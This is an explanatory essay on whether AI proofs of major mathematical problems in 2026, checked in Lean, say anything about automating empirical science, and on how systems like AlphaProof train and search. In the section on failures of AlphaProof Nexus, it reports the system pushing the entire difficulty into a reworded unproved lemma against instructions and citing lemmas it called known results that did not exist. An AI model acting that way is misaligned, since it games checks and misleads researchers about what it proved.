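# Whether AI results in formal mathematics predict the automation of empirical science

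## What is being inferred from the mathematical results?

In 2026 AI systems settled many open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood since 1859. Many observers took the results as a sign of what AI will soon do in the rest of science. Most of the rest is empirical science, which includes fields such as chemistry, biology and much of physics, where researchers check claims by experiment or observation rather than proof. Automating empirical science would mean that AI systems carry out the whole cycle of question, hypothesis, experiment, analysis and revision with little human help. That is a much larger task than proving theorems, and people who argue over whether success in mathematics predicts the automation of empirical science often have different predictions in mind.

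### Proofs and experimental findings

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted, though mathematicians usually believe it is true. A proof is a chain of steps that each follow logically from axioms (the agreed starting assumptions) or from results that already have proofs. A conjecture becomes a theorem when someone proves it. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture.

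Traditionally, other mathematicians checked a proof by reading it, which takes months for an important result (Kit Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). A proof assistant is software that checks every step instead, provided that someone has first translated the statement and the argument from mathematical prose into a language the software can read. Mathematicians call this translation formalization. The most used proof assistant is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 and a non-profit, the Lean FRO, now develops. Its users share Mathlib, a library of definitions and finished proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose members formalized the prime number theorem, an old result about how common the primes are. The workshop was useful because it added lemmas, smaller results on the way to the main one,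 to the library for anyone to build on, even though nobody doubted the theorem itself.

Until very recently, formalization was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). By September 2026, an AI model could formalize and check one of the year's hardest proofs in 17 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

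When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. A bug in the checker could in principle let an invalid proof through, so people run several independent checkers on important results.

An experimental finding has no comparable end point. A biologist who reports that a drug shrinks tumours in mice has measurements from particular animals in a particular laboratory. Those measurements may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, because of chance, a contaminated sample, or some difference between those mice and others. To remove the doubt, someone has to repeat the experiment or run a better one, because reading the report more carefully isn't enough.

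The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use to describe moving fluids, illustrate the gap between mathematical proof and empirical science. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous medium rather than as individual molecules. OpenAI's system proved that, under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach a "singularity" in a finite time, meaning that its speed grows without bound. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so near the singularity the equations no longer describe it well, and one would have to follow the individual molecules. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that mathematicians and physicists do not expect the breakdown to happen in the physical world. Lean can certify the theorem, but finding out what water does requires measurement.

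### The results, and what people did in each

At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. People translated the problems into formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on a solution, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary prose and within the contestants' time limit. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the organizers had already found questions that were worth asking and possible to answer.

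Research problems offer no such assurance. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest of them. An early landmark was a result on the unit-distance problem, posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows faster than *n* by a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. They had reason to be careful because OpenAI had recently been criticized for overstating GPT-5's part in solving other Erdős problems.

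Navier–Stokes followed on 8 September 2026. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each in 2000. A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI's own account, staff picked the problems after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove the conjecture. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved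 agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Directing agents in this way is a fair part of what the head of a research group does, though it involves no proving.

The agents also had human mathematics to start from. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the proof follows a strategy close to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year working on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with the help of language models, and on 15 August used it to show that the Euler equations can break down. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it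 had trained its model on the drafts that the pair had put into OpenAI's coding tool, but got no answer, according to a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It adds that the two proofs differ significantly. The dispute is mostly about credit, but it matters here because completing a promising human programme in four days demonstrates a different ability from devising one.

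Both teams relied on Lean. Buckmaster held back one further result because its Lean verification had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

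On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, the most important of which was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero). These zeros govern how far the primes stray from their average spacing. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero, apart from a family of well-understood "trivial" ones, lies on the vertical line in the complex plane with real part 1/2. The quasi version says only that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. The proof relied in part on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. They and other number theorists worked through the proof and understood it, but found no new concepts in it. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann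 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. An earlier announcement, in August, concerned a lesser result about the zeta function, which Claude had produced after someone at Anthropic asked it to work on the hypothesis. Two staff mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined that result while a third colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

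Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, and nobody had to. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output file.
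- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He completed most of his checks on the day of release.

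It is harder to say how much of the proof is Alpöge's. In the statement that Yates quotes, Alpöge wrote that he believed he had discovered it "working with Claude", which leaves the division of labour open. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises Alpöge's guidance, arguing that an exceptional mathematician steered the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The first claim is well supported, but it does not show that the steering was necessary, and Anthropic has not released the full logs, which might show whether it was. There is also some evidence against the second claim, since the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) says in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that other AI agents produced serious proofs with no human input in the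 days after the Riemann proof.

### Three predictions of different strength

The most modest conclusion people draw is that AI will speed up the mathematical parts of science. This requires only that a science needs some mathematics done and that AI can do it. The results bear almost directly on this conclusion, and it is hard to find anyone who disputes it.

A bolder prediction is that AI will soon do many of the research tasks in empirical fields, such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, thinks that this has begun. He writes that AI systems can already do highly autonomous research, and that the scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. He also lists failings that still make supervision necessary, including invented facts and limited robustness. But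 Jedlička bases his argument on a survey of AI systems across the sciences, in which theorem proving is one item, and does not infer progress in other fields from results in mathematics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, holds that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his post in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Whether the claim covers empirical science depends largely on what "definitely" means. A Lean proof passes or fails, while a three-year drug trial is also a test but is slow and expensive, and its answer may be wrong.

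Another reason Yudkowsky gives for treating the Riemann hypothesis as better evidence than the earlier results is that, for decades, people had named it in advance as the problem whose solution would be a warning. A company that tries its models on hundreds of open problems and announces the ones they solve will produce an impressive list even if its models are good only at an odd subset of mathematics. One could reasonably suspect this of the earlier results. His argument is a good reply to the worry about selection within mathematics, but it does not address the worry that mathematics is itself the favourable case, since it is the one science in which software can check every step of an answer.

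The boldest prediction is that AI will soon automate all of empirical science. Neuroskeptic poses it as a reader's question, whether an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also settle every open question in science. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the proof is the beginning of superintelligence, in which case the answer would be yes. Marcus replies that the result does not amount to artificial general intelligence, because a general intelligence would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. If the guidance was needed, this is a fair reply to the claim that such a system already exists. It is a weaker reply to a forecast, since systems that need guidance in 2026 may need less of it in 2028. The main problem with the prediction is how much of the work AI would have to do. AI could take over the literature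 reviews, the hypotheses and the statistics, and a field would still not be automated if people had to grow the cells and decide whether a strange measurement was a discovery or the result of a faulty instrument.

### Three ways in which mathematics could be evidence

Anyone who settles on one of these predictions still has to explain why a theorem about prime numbers is relevant to it. There are three possible explanations, and they support different conclusions.

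One inference is that AI will speed up scientific research by making mathematics easier, since researchers use theorems and calculations. Neuroskeptic argues that this depends on the science. Getting the mathematics right is a huge part of the work in physics, so Neuroskeptic expects the advances to lead quickly to progress there. In biology and the social sciences, Neuroskeptic writes, "the bottleneck on progress is almost never a lack of mathematical proofs", and better mathematics will not by itself drive those fields forward.

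If mathematics takes up a share *m* of the time a research project needs, and AI cuts that time to zero while the rest stays the same, the project runs faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *m*). As hypothetical examples, the factor is 2.5 for a theorist who spends 60% of the time on mathematics, and about 1.05 for a laboratory that spends 5%. No further improvement in the mathematics can raise these factors. However, the formula ignores an effect that could matter a good deal, which is that better theory sometimes lets people skip experiments and so reduces the laboratory's other 95% too.

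Neuroskeptic's claim is only about proofs. Biologists do rely on statistics and mathematical models, and an AI that was better at those could help them even if no biologist ever needed a new theorem.

The famous results are poor examples of mathematics as an input to science, even to physics. Neuroskeptic points out that the Riemann hypothesis has little direct importance for science and that people already assumed it was true. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that settling the Navier–Stokes problem either way would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate. Practitioners already know from long use what fluid simulations can and cannot do. If AI mathematics speeds up physics, it will more likely do so through the ordinary derivations and calculations that physicists need every week.

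Mathematics could also be evidence through *transfer*, in which training in one field improves performance in another. A model that has learned to prove theorems may have picked up habits that help with any careful reasoning, such as splitting a problem into parts or dropping an approach that isn't working. If so, training on proofs would make the model better at planning experiments, even in a field that uses no theorems. Yudkowsky's remark is closer to this account than to the others, although he speaks of methods that generalize, which could mean training afresh on tests from each new field. Neuroskeptic gives a reason for caution. With Lean, an AI can try any number of approaches to a problem and keep only those that pass, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many failed on the way to the Riemann proof. Science needs data, and nobody can be perfectly confident in data. A skill that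 developed where bad ideas have almost no consequences and are always detected may be less useful where neither is true.

The remaining possibility is a *common cause*. Better general training, or more of it, may improve a model in both mathematics and biology without either improvement producing the other. OpenAI's descriptions of its models offer some support for this. The model that refuted Erdős's conjecture was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics, eWeek reports. OpenAI said the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had shown unprecedented results on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics". This evidence is only suggestive, because a model described as general-purpose may still have had a great deal of mathematics in its training, and the description does not specify how much.

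Transfer and common cause are easy to confuse, because under both, a model that gets better at proofs also gets better at science. The difference would show if an AI laboratory dropped mathematics from its training and spent the effort elsewhere. Its models would then get worse at science, or improve more slowly, under transfer, but would progress much as before under a common cause. In the second case, mathematical results would be informative about scientific ability only as long as the two move together, and would be of little use to anyone who can measure scientific ability directly.

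## How does a proof checker help an AI system learn to prove theorems?

A proof assistant such as Lean can check an AI system's attempts during training, so the system can learn from far more proofs than people have ever written in Lean. After training, the proof assistant can pick out one correct proof from thousands of wrong ones. AlphaProof, one of the two Google DeepMind systems behind the 2024 Olympiad result, benefits in both ways. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail. AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for the attempts that an automatic checker accepts.

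### AlphaProof's training loop

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, short commands that each change the list of goals still to prove. For example, the induction tactic can split the goal of proving a statement for every whole number from 0 up into two smaller goals: proving it for 0, and proving that if it holds for any given number, it also holds for the next. Lean either carries out a tactic or returns an error, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

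AlphaProof's core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The network reads the current goals and produces a list of tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each of which pairs a set of goals with the tactic a person used there. At that point the network could imitate human Lean proofs. The reinforcement learning came next, in a loop of four steps:

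1. A version of DeepMind's language model Gemini translates problems from ordinary prose into Lean. Over the whole project it turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, because it produced many versions of each.
2. A scheduling program hands a statement to one of many copies of AlphaProof and tells it, at random, either to prove the statement or to disprove it.
3. The network proposes tactics, and Lean runs each one and rejects those that fail. The attempt ends with a complete proof, a complete disproof or an exhausted budget.
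4. The system throws away the failed attempts and trains the network to predict the tactics in the successful ones. Those tactics become more probable in similar positions, and the improved network goes back to step 2.

Nobody had to supply a solution to any of the 80 million statements. The translations didn't have to be right either, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as reliably. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator produced a correct Lean version only 60% of the time. The loop did need a lot of computing power. It took about 80,000 days of work by a single TPU, Google's specialised AI chip, and the translations took roughly another 100,000.

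The standard mathematics for this kind of learning is the policy gradient. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the network chooses tactic *a* when the remaining goals are *s*. Let *R* be 1 if Lean accepts the finished proof and 0 otherwise. The average of *R* over many attempts is the success rate, *J*. To raise it, training moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R* × Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ]

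Here E is the average over attempts, the sum runs over the steps *t* of an attempt, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen tactic more probable. Lean always responds to a given tactic in the same way, so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tactics, and the logarithm turns that product into the sum in the formula.

When *R* is 0 the term vanishes, so a failed attempt changes nothing. When *R* is 1, every tactic in the proof becomes more probable, including any that didn't help. Over many attempts the effect on unhelpful tactics averages out, because a tactic that makes no difference appears in successful proofs no more often than its probability predicts. Many systems replace *R* with *R* − *b*, where *b* is the average success rate on the problem. If a model solves a problem once in four attempts, a success then counts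 for +0.75 and a failure for −0.25, so failures make their tactics less probable. In both versions, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

AlphaProof uses a variant of this scheme. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs, and the network learns from this score to estimate how many steps remain. It learns which tactics to choose by imitating successful attempts, which moves its parameters along the same sum of ∇ log π terms as the formula does when *R* is 1. The main difference is that the attempts come from a search guided by the network, rather than from the network's choices alone.

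The choice of problems matters because a system learns nothing from problems it can't solve and little from easy ones. AlphaProof's scheduler favours statements that the system has proved on some recent attempts but not on others. According to the paper's supplement, Hubert and colleagues gave such a statement ten times the weight of one that AlphaProof kept failing to settle, and a thousand times the weight of one it had mastered. With 80 million statements of every difficulty, there were nearly always some at the edge of what the network could do. A field with only a few hundred checkable problems could have a perfect checker and still lack problems of the right difficulty for each stage of learning.

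### Searching for a proof, and training on a single problem

AlphaProof doesn't commit to one line of reasoning. It builds a tree whose branches are the tactics it has tried, and it chooses where to look next by giving each available tactic a score:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (*n*(*a*) + 1)

*Q*(*a*) is high when the proof seems close to completion after tactic *a*. It is 1 if one step remains and about 0.37 if 100 remain. *P*(*a*) reflects the network's estimate of how promising the tactic is, *N* is the number of times the search has gone through this position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of times it chose *a* there. The second term shrinks for a tactic as the search keeps choosing it, which steers the search toward tactics it has chosen less often. The factor *c* sets the balance between the two terms.

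Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. The search then concentrates on the goal that looks hardest, since proving the others is useless if that one fails. It also rates the split by its longest branch rather than by the total number of steps, which encourages the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

For the hardest problems, DeepMind added training at test time. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its whole training loop on these variants and the original, which tailors it to that problem. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on three collections of competition problems: miniF2F, from school contests; past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry; and problems from the Putnam, a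 contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the bottom row, the system uses 360,000 times as much computing as in the top row but solves less than twice as many IMO problems. Lean's checks stay reliable however long the system runs, so extra computing keeps producing correct proofs, but the computing needed for each additional proof rises steeply.

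The results also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Lean is equally strict in all three subjects, so something other than the checker must explain the gap. One possible explanation is the supply of training problems, because the translator correctly translated 81% of the algebra problems in its IMO test but only 33% of those in combinatorics.

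At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof used Lean to reject wrong answers as well as to confirm proofs. Several problems required finding an answer, such as all the functions with some property, before proving it. Gemini guessed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then spent days on test-time training for each of the three problems it solved.

### Why cheap checking makes a weak prover strong

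*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the AI explores possible proofs and Lean checks them. This can achieve a lot even if the AI is usually wrong, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a single try at a proof succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000. The probability that at least one of 50,000 independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 99.3%. On average, five of the 50,000 proofs would be correct, but a mathematician could not realistically read them all to find those five. Lean can find them with no human effort, provided it almost never accepts a wrong proof.

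The assumption that tries are independent is weak, because tries by the same model tend to fail in the same way. If the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, its chance of success may be so close to zero that 50,000 tries are no better than 50.

Checking the parts of a proof separately helps even more. Suppose a proof consists of ten independent lemmas, and the system has a one in ten chance of proving each lemma on each try. If it must prove all ten in the same try, its chance of success is (1/10)¹⁰, so it will need ten billion tries on average. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the system can keep the ones it has already proved, so it needs only about ten tries per lemma, or 100 in total.

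Real formal proofs often have many more than ten parts. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated the proofs of seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean. Its three runs contained 44, 111 and 147 separately proved pieces. A system with a 90% chance of getting each piece right would get all 44 right in a single attempt about 1% of the time, and all 147 about once in five million attempts.

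The calculation leaves out the work of finding the lemmas. A person or system has to come up with ten true statements that together imply the theorem and are each much easier to prove than the theorem. Lean can confirm that a proposed set of lemmas implies the theorem, but it can't find a good set.

### Proof search on open problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested these ideas on research problems with a successor system, AlphaProof Nexus. The system receives a Lean file containing a theorem whose proof is replaced by "sorry", a placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. Its task is to produce a file with no "sorry" left.

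The simplest version pairs Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, with the proof checker Lean. The model edits the file, and Lean checks it after each edit and returns any error messages. If a session ends with gaps still in the proof, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. Many copies work separately until one finishes. The checker guides this search but doesn't train the model, whose parameters stay the same throughout.

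A fuller version can also call on AlphaProof to fill small gaps, and its copies share a collection of unfinished proofs. Lean cannot measure which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success, so DeepMind had a cheaper model compare them and turned its judgements into ratings like those of chess players. A bad rating wastes computing time but doesn't let a false proof through, because Lean still checks the final result.

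Erdős problem 125 illustrates how the system splits up a proof. It concerns sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers, in a sense that the next part of this section makes precise. In one session AlphaProof proved every goal but one, and the remaining goal was essentially the whole theorem. The language model divided it into three smaller claims: that some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together, that the sums leave large gaps at those sizes, and that the answer follows from these two facts. AlphaProof then proved all three, so the answer to the problem is no.

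The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in a public collection. It solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars of computing, not counting what was spent on the 344 failures. The successes cluster in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts.

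Such a count is not quite a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an earlier project that reported 13 results from 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. Some of the 13 were solutions that already existed in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open. The 353 problems also come from a catalogue, and some may have stayed open because few people tried them.

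When Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simple version on the nine solved problems, it solved all nine, although at a higher cost on the hardest ones. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did the simple version with smaller language models. The test is slightly unfair because the team chose problems that the full version had solved. Even so, it suggests that by 2026 a strong general model with access to Lean could do more on research problems than a smaller network that had learned mainly from Lean. A checker was very useful to both, but most of the difference seems to have come from the language model.

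The failures show how much depends on finding good lemmas. In a sample of unsolved problems, the system often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved lemma that was just the theorem slightly reworded, even when instructed not to. In other cases, it relied on lemmas it described as known results, but the team found that they did not exist. Lean prevented both kinds of failure from passing as proofs but could not supply the missing idea.

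### What Lean does not check

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and sometimes it doesn't. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a famous theorem about prime numbers, in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The file mistakenly defined "prime" in a way that no number satisfied. Isabelle correctly accepted the proof, because any claim about all the members of an empty set is true, but the proof established nothing about actual primes.

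AlphaProof Nexus encountered a subtler case in problem 125. The original wording referred to the "density" of the sums, and the Lean version used natural density, which is the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set, in the limit as *N* grows. For some sets this limit does not exist. After the system proved that version, the statement's maintainers changed it to lower density, which is the lowest level that the share keeps coming back to and which always exists. The system then solved the corrected problem too. Problem 741(i) had a similar ambiguity, and the system also solved its corrected version.

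A translation can also match the wording of a problem but not what its author meant. One problem came from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and the system solved a version in which certain functions took real values. Green then explained that he had meant complex values. The system could not settle that version directly, but a numerical search found a possible counterexample, and the system proved that it worked.

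A mistranslated statement does little harm in training, where AlphaProof can learn from a proof of almost anything, but it can make a result worthless to someone who wants an answer to a particular question. The more proofs a system produces, the more statements people have to inspect, and an automated search will tend to prove faulty statements first if the fault makes them easier to prove. Tsoukalas and colleagues partly addressed this problem for the number-sequence conjectures by making the system prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it tried the conjecture. People then reviewed the statements by hand. The risk was unusually small for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement before the proof arrived.

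Lean also provides no measure of whether a theorem is worth proving. AlphaProof's scheduler has a measure its designers call "interestingness", but it depends only on how often the system has recently solved a problem. Hubert and colleagues describe mathematical taste as an open research question. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, argue that the true value of a proof is in the insights and tools it gives the rest of mathematics, and no proof assistant measures those. The logician Jeremy Avigad, quoted by DeDeo and Duede, calls an AI-completed formalization of a well-known theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions "close to worthless" on its own. His reasons are that nobody had doubted the theorem and that the human participants had wanted to understand it better and build up the library.

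A proof can also pass every check while nobody understands it. The examples in AlphaProof's supplement include long stretches of dense code with no explanation of the strategy. In January 2026, Erdős problem 728 became the first that mathematicians recognized as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a system called Aristotle produced the proof as Lean code. A mathematician ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof before someone wrote a readable version. AlphaProof Nexus needed similar help. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi chose suitable problems, validated the solutions and co-wrote the readable proofs.

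However, formal proofs can sometimes make understanding easier. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found that they could learn something about a problem even from the system's failed attempts. Lean had already checked the finished parts, so they could focus entirely on the gaps.

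## Are the gains specific to mathematics or part of a general improvement?

Chemists and biologists have no checker like Lean, so if AI systems proved the theorems of 2026 mainly because they could learn from Lean and search with it, the results predict little about empirical science. The results predict much more if the systems became better at research problems of every kind and the improvement showed first in mathematics.

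Both explanations could be partly true. A model might need a checker while it learns to prove theorems and then work without one, much as a student can write a sound proof alone after years of marked homework.

### Proofs found without Lean

AlphaProof depended on Lean at the 2024 Olympiad, but the systems that reached gold-medal scores a year later wrote their proofs in prose. Outsiders could match them using models they had not trained. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline in which a model writes a proof, a language model checks it separately for mistakes, and the first model then revises it. *How useful is AI for research?* (Hsu, 2026) reports that leading models solved five of the six problems with this pipeline, while they typically solved one on their own. Checking made a large difference, as it had for AlphaProof, but the checker was a language model reading prose rather than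 Lean.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture suggests that Lean is not essential for research problems either. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. It implies two other central conjectures in analysis, and human mathematicians had proved it only in two dimensions. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI had an AI-generated proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and finished the Lean version the next day.

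These dates show that the complete argument existed before the complete Lean proof, though agents could have used Lean to check individual lemmas during the search. OpenAI published both versions. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

Many other AI proofs had no complete Lean version when they appeared. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the 372 problems it counted in OpenAI's release of 6 October came with a full Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI claimed full or partial results on roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems the model attempted. The model probably did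 not need Lean to find worthwhile results, since so many of them came without a full Lean proof.

### First Proof

Companies choose which of their successes to announce, so a test set by outsiders, such as First Proof, is more informative. The mathematicians who organise First Proof collect questions that researchers have answered in the course of their own work but whose answers they haven't yet published. A model can't have memorised the proof, but the organisers know that a fairly short one exists.

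The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted ten lemmas from their unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. The best public models had proved only two in the organisers' own trials. Amateurs and mathematicians who linked several models added just one more.

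Aletheia takes questions in ordinary language. Chen and Jiang describe a loop in which a Gemini model drafts, checks and corrects an answer, and searches the web to confirm that the theorems it relies on exist.

It was hard to tell how much the models had done alone. OpenAI originally claimed six proofs. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a paper from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, notes that the prompt for Problem 6 told the model to try a "BSS barrier type argument", a known technique. GPT-5.2 Pro had also apparently solved some of the problems before the challenge began. Google said that nobody had helped Aletheia, but the organisers could not confirm this.

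For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. They gave each system ten new problems and 24 hours to return its answers, with no human help. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Before the test, the contributors had tried their problems on several weaker models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten. The organisers had also dropped a problem that followed immediately from a published result. The ten problems were therefore probably harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas.

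At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Problem 5 asked whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors had taken four to five weeks to prove that it can't. One system proved this by a different method, which impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a geometry question that had taken the mathematician Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work. The time a problem takes people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

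Similarity to published work better predicted whether the systems would solve a problem. Three systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem. Some reused his terminology and labels without citing him.

First Proof (2026) reports the results of the third batch, from October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls several commercial models many times, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none, although it cost about $2,000 to run.

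| Batch | Who ran the systems | Best system | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The entrants | 6 of 10, one disputed | 5 of 10 |
| June 2026 | The organisers | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| October 2026 | The organisers | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the problems changed each time and the scoring changed in October to penalise wrong answers. The June figure of seven may also be slightly too high, because ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3 passed even though it settled the question for only some of the values the problem asked about. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's June score as "six or seven".

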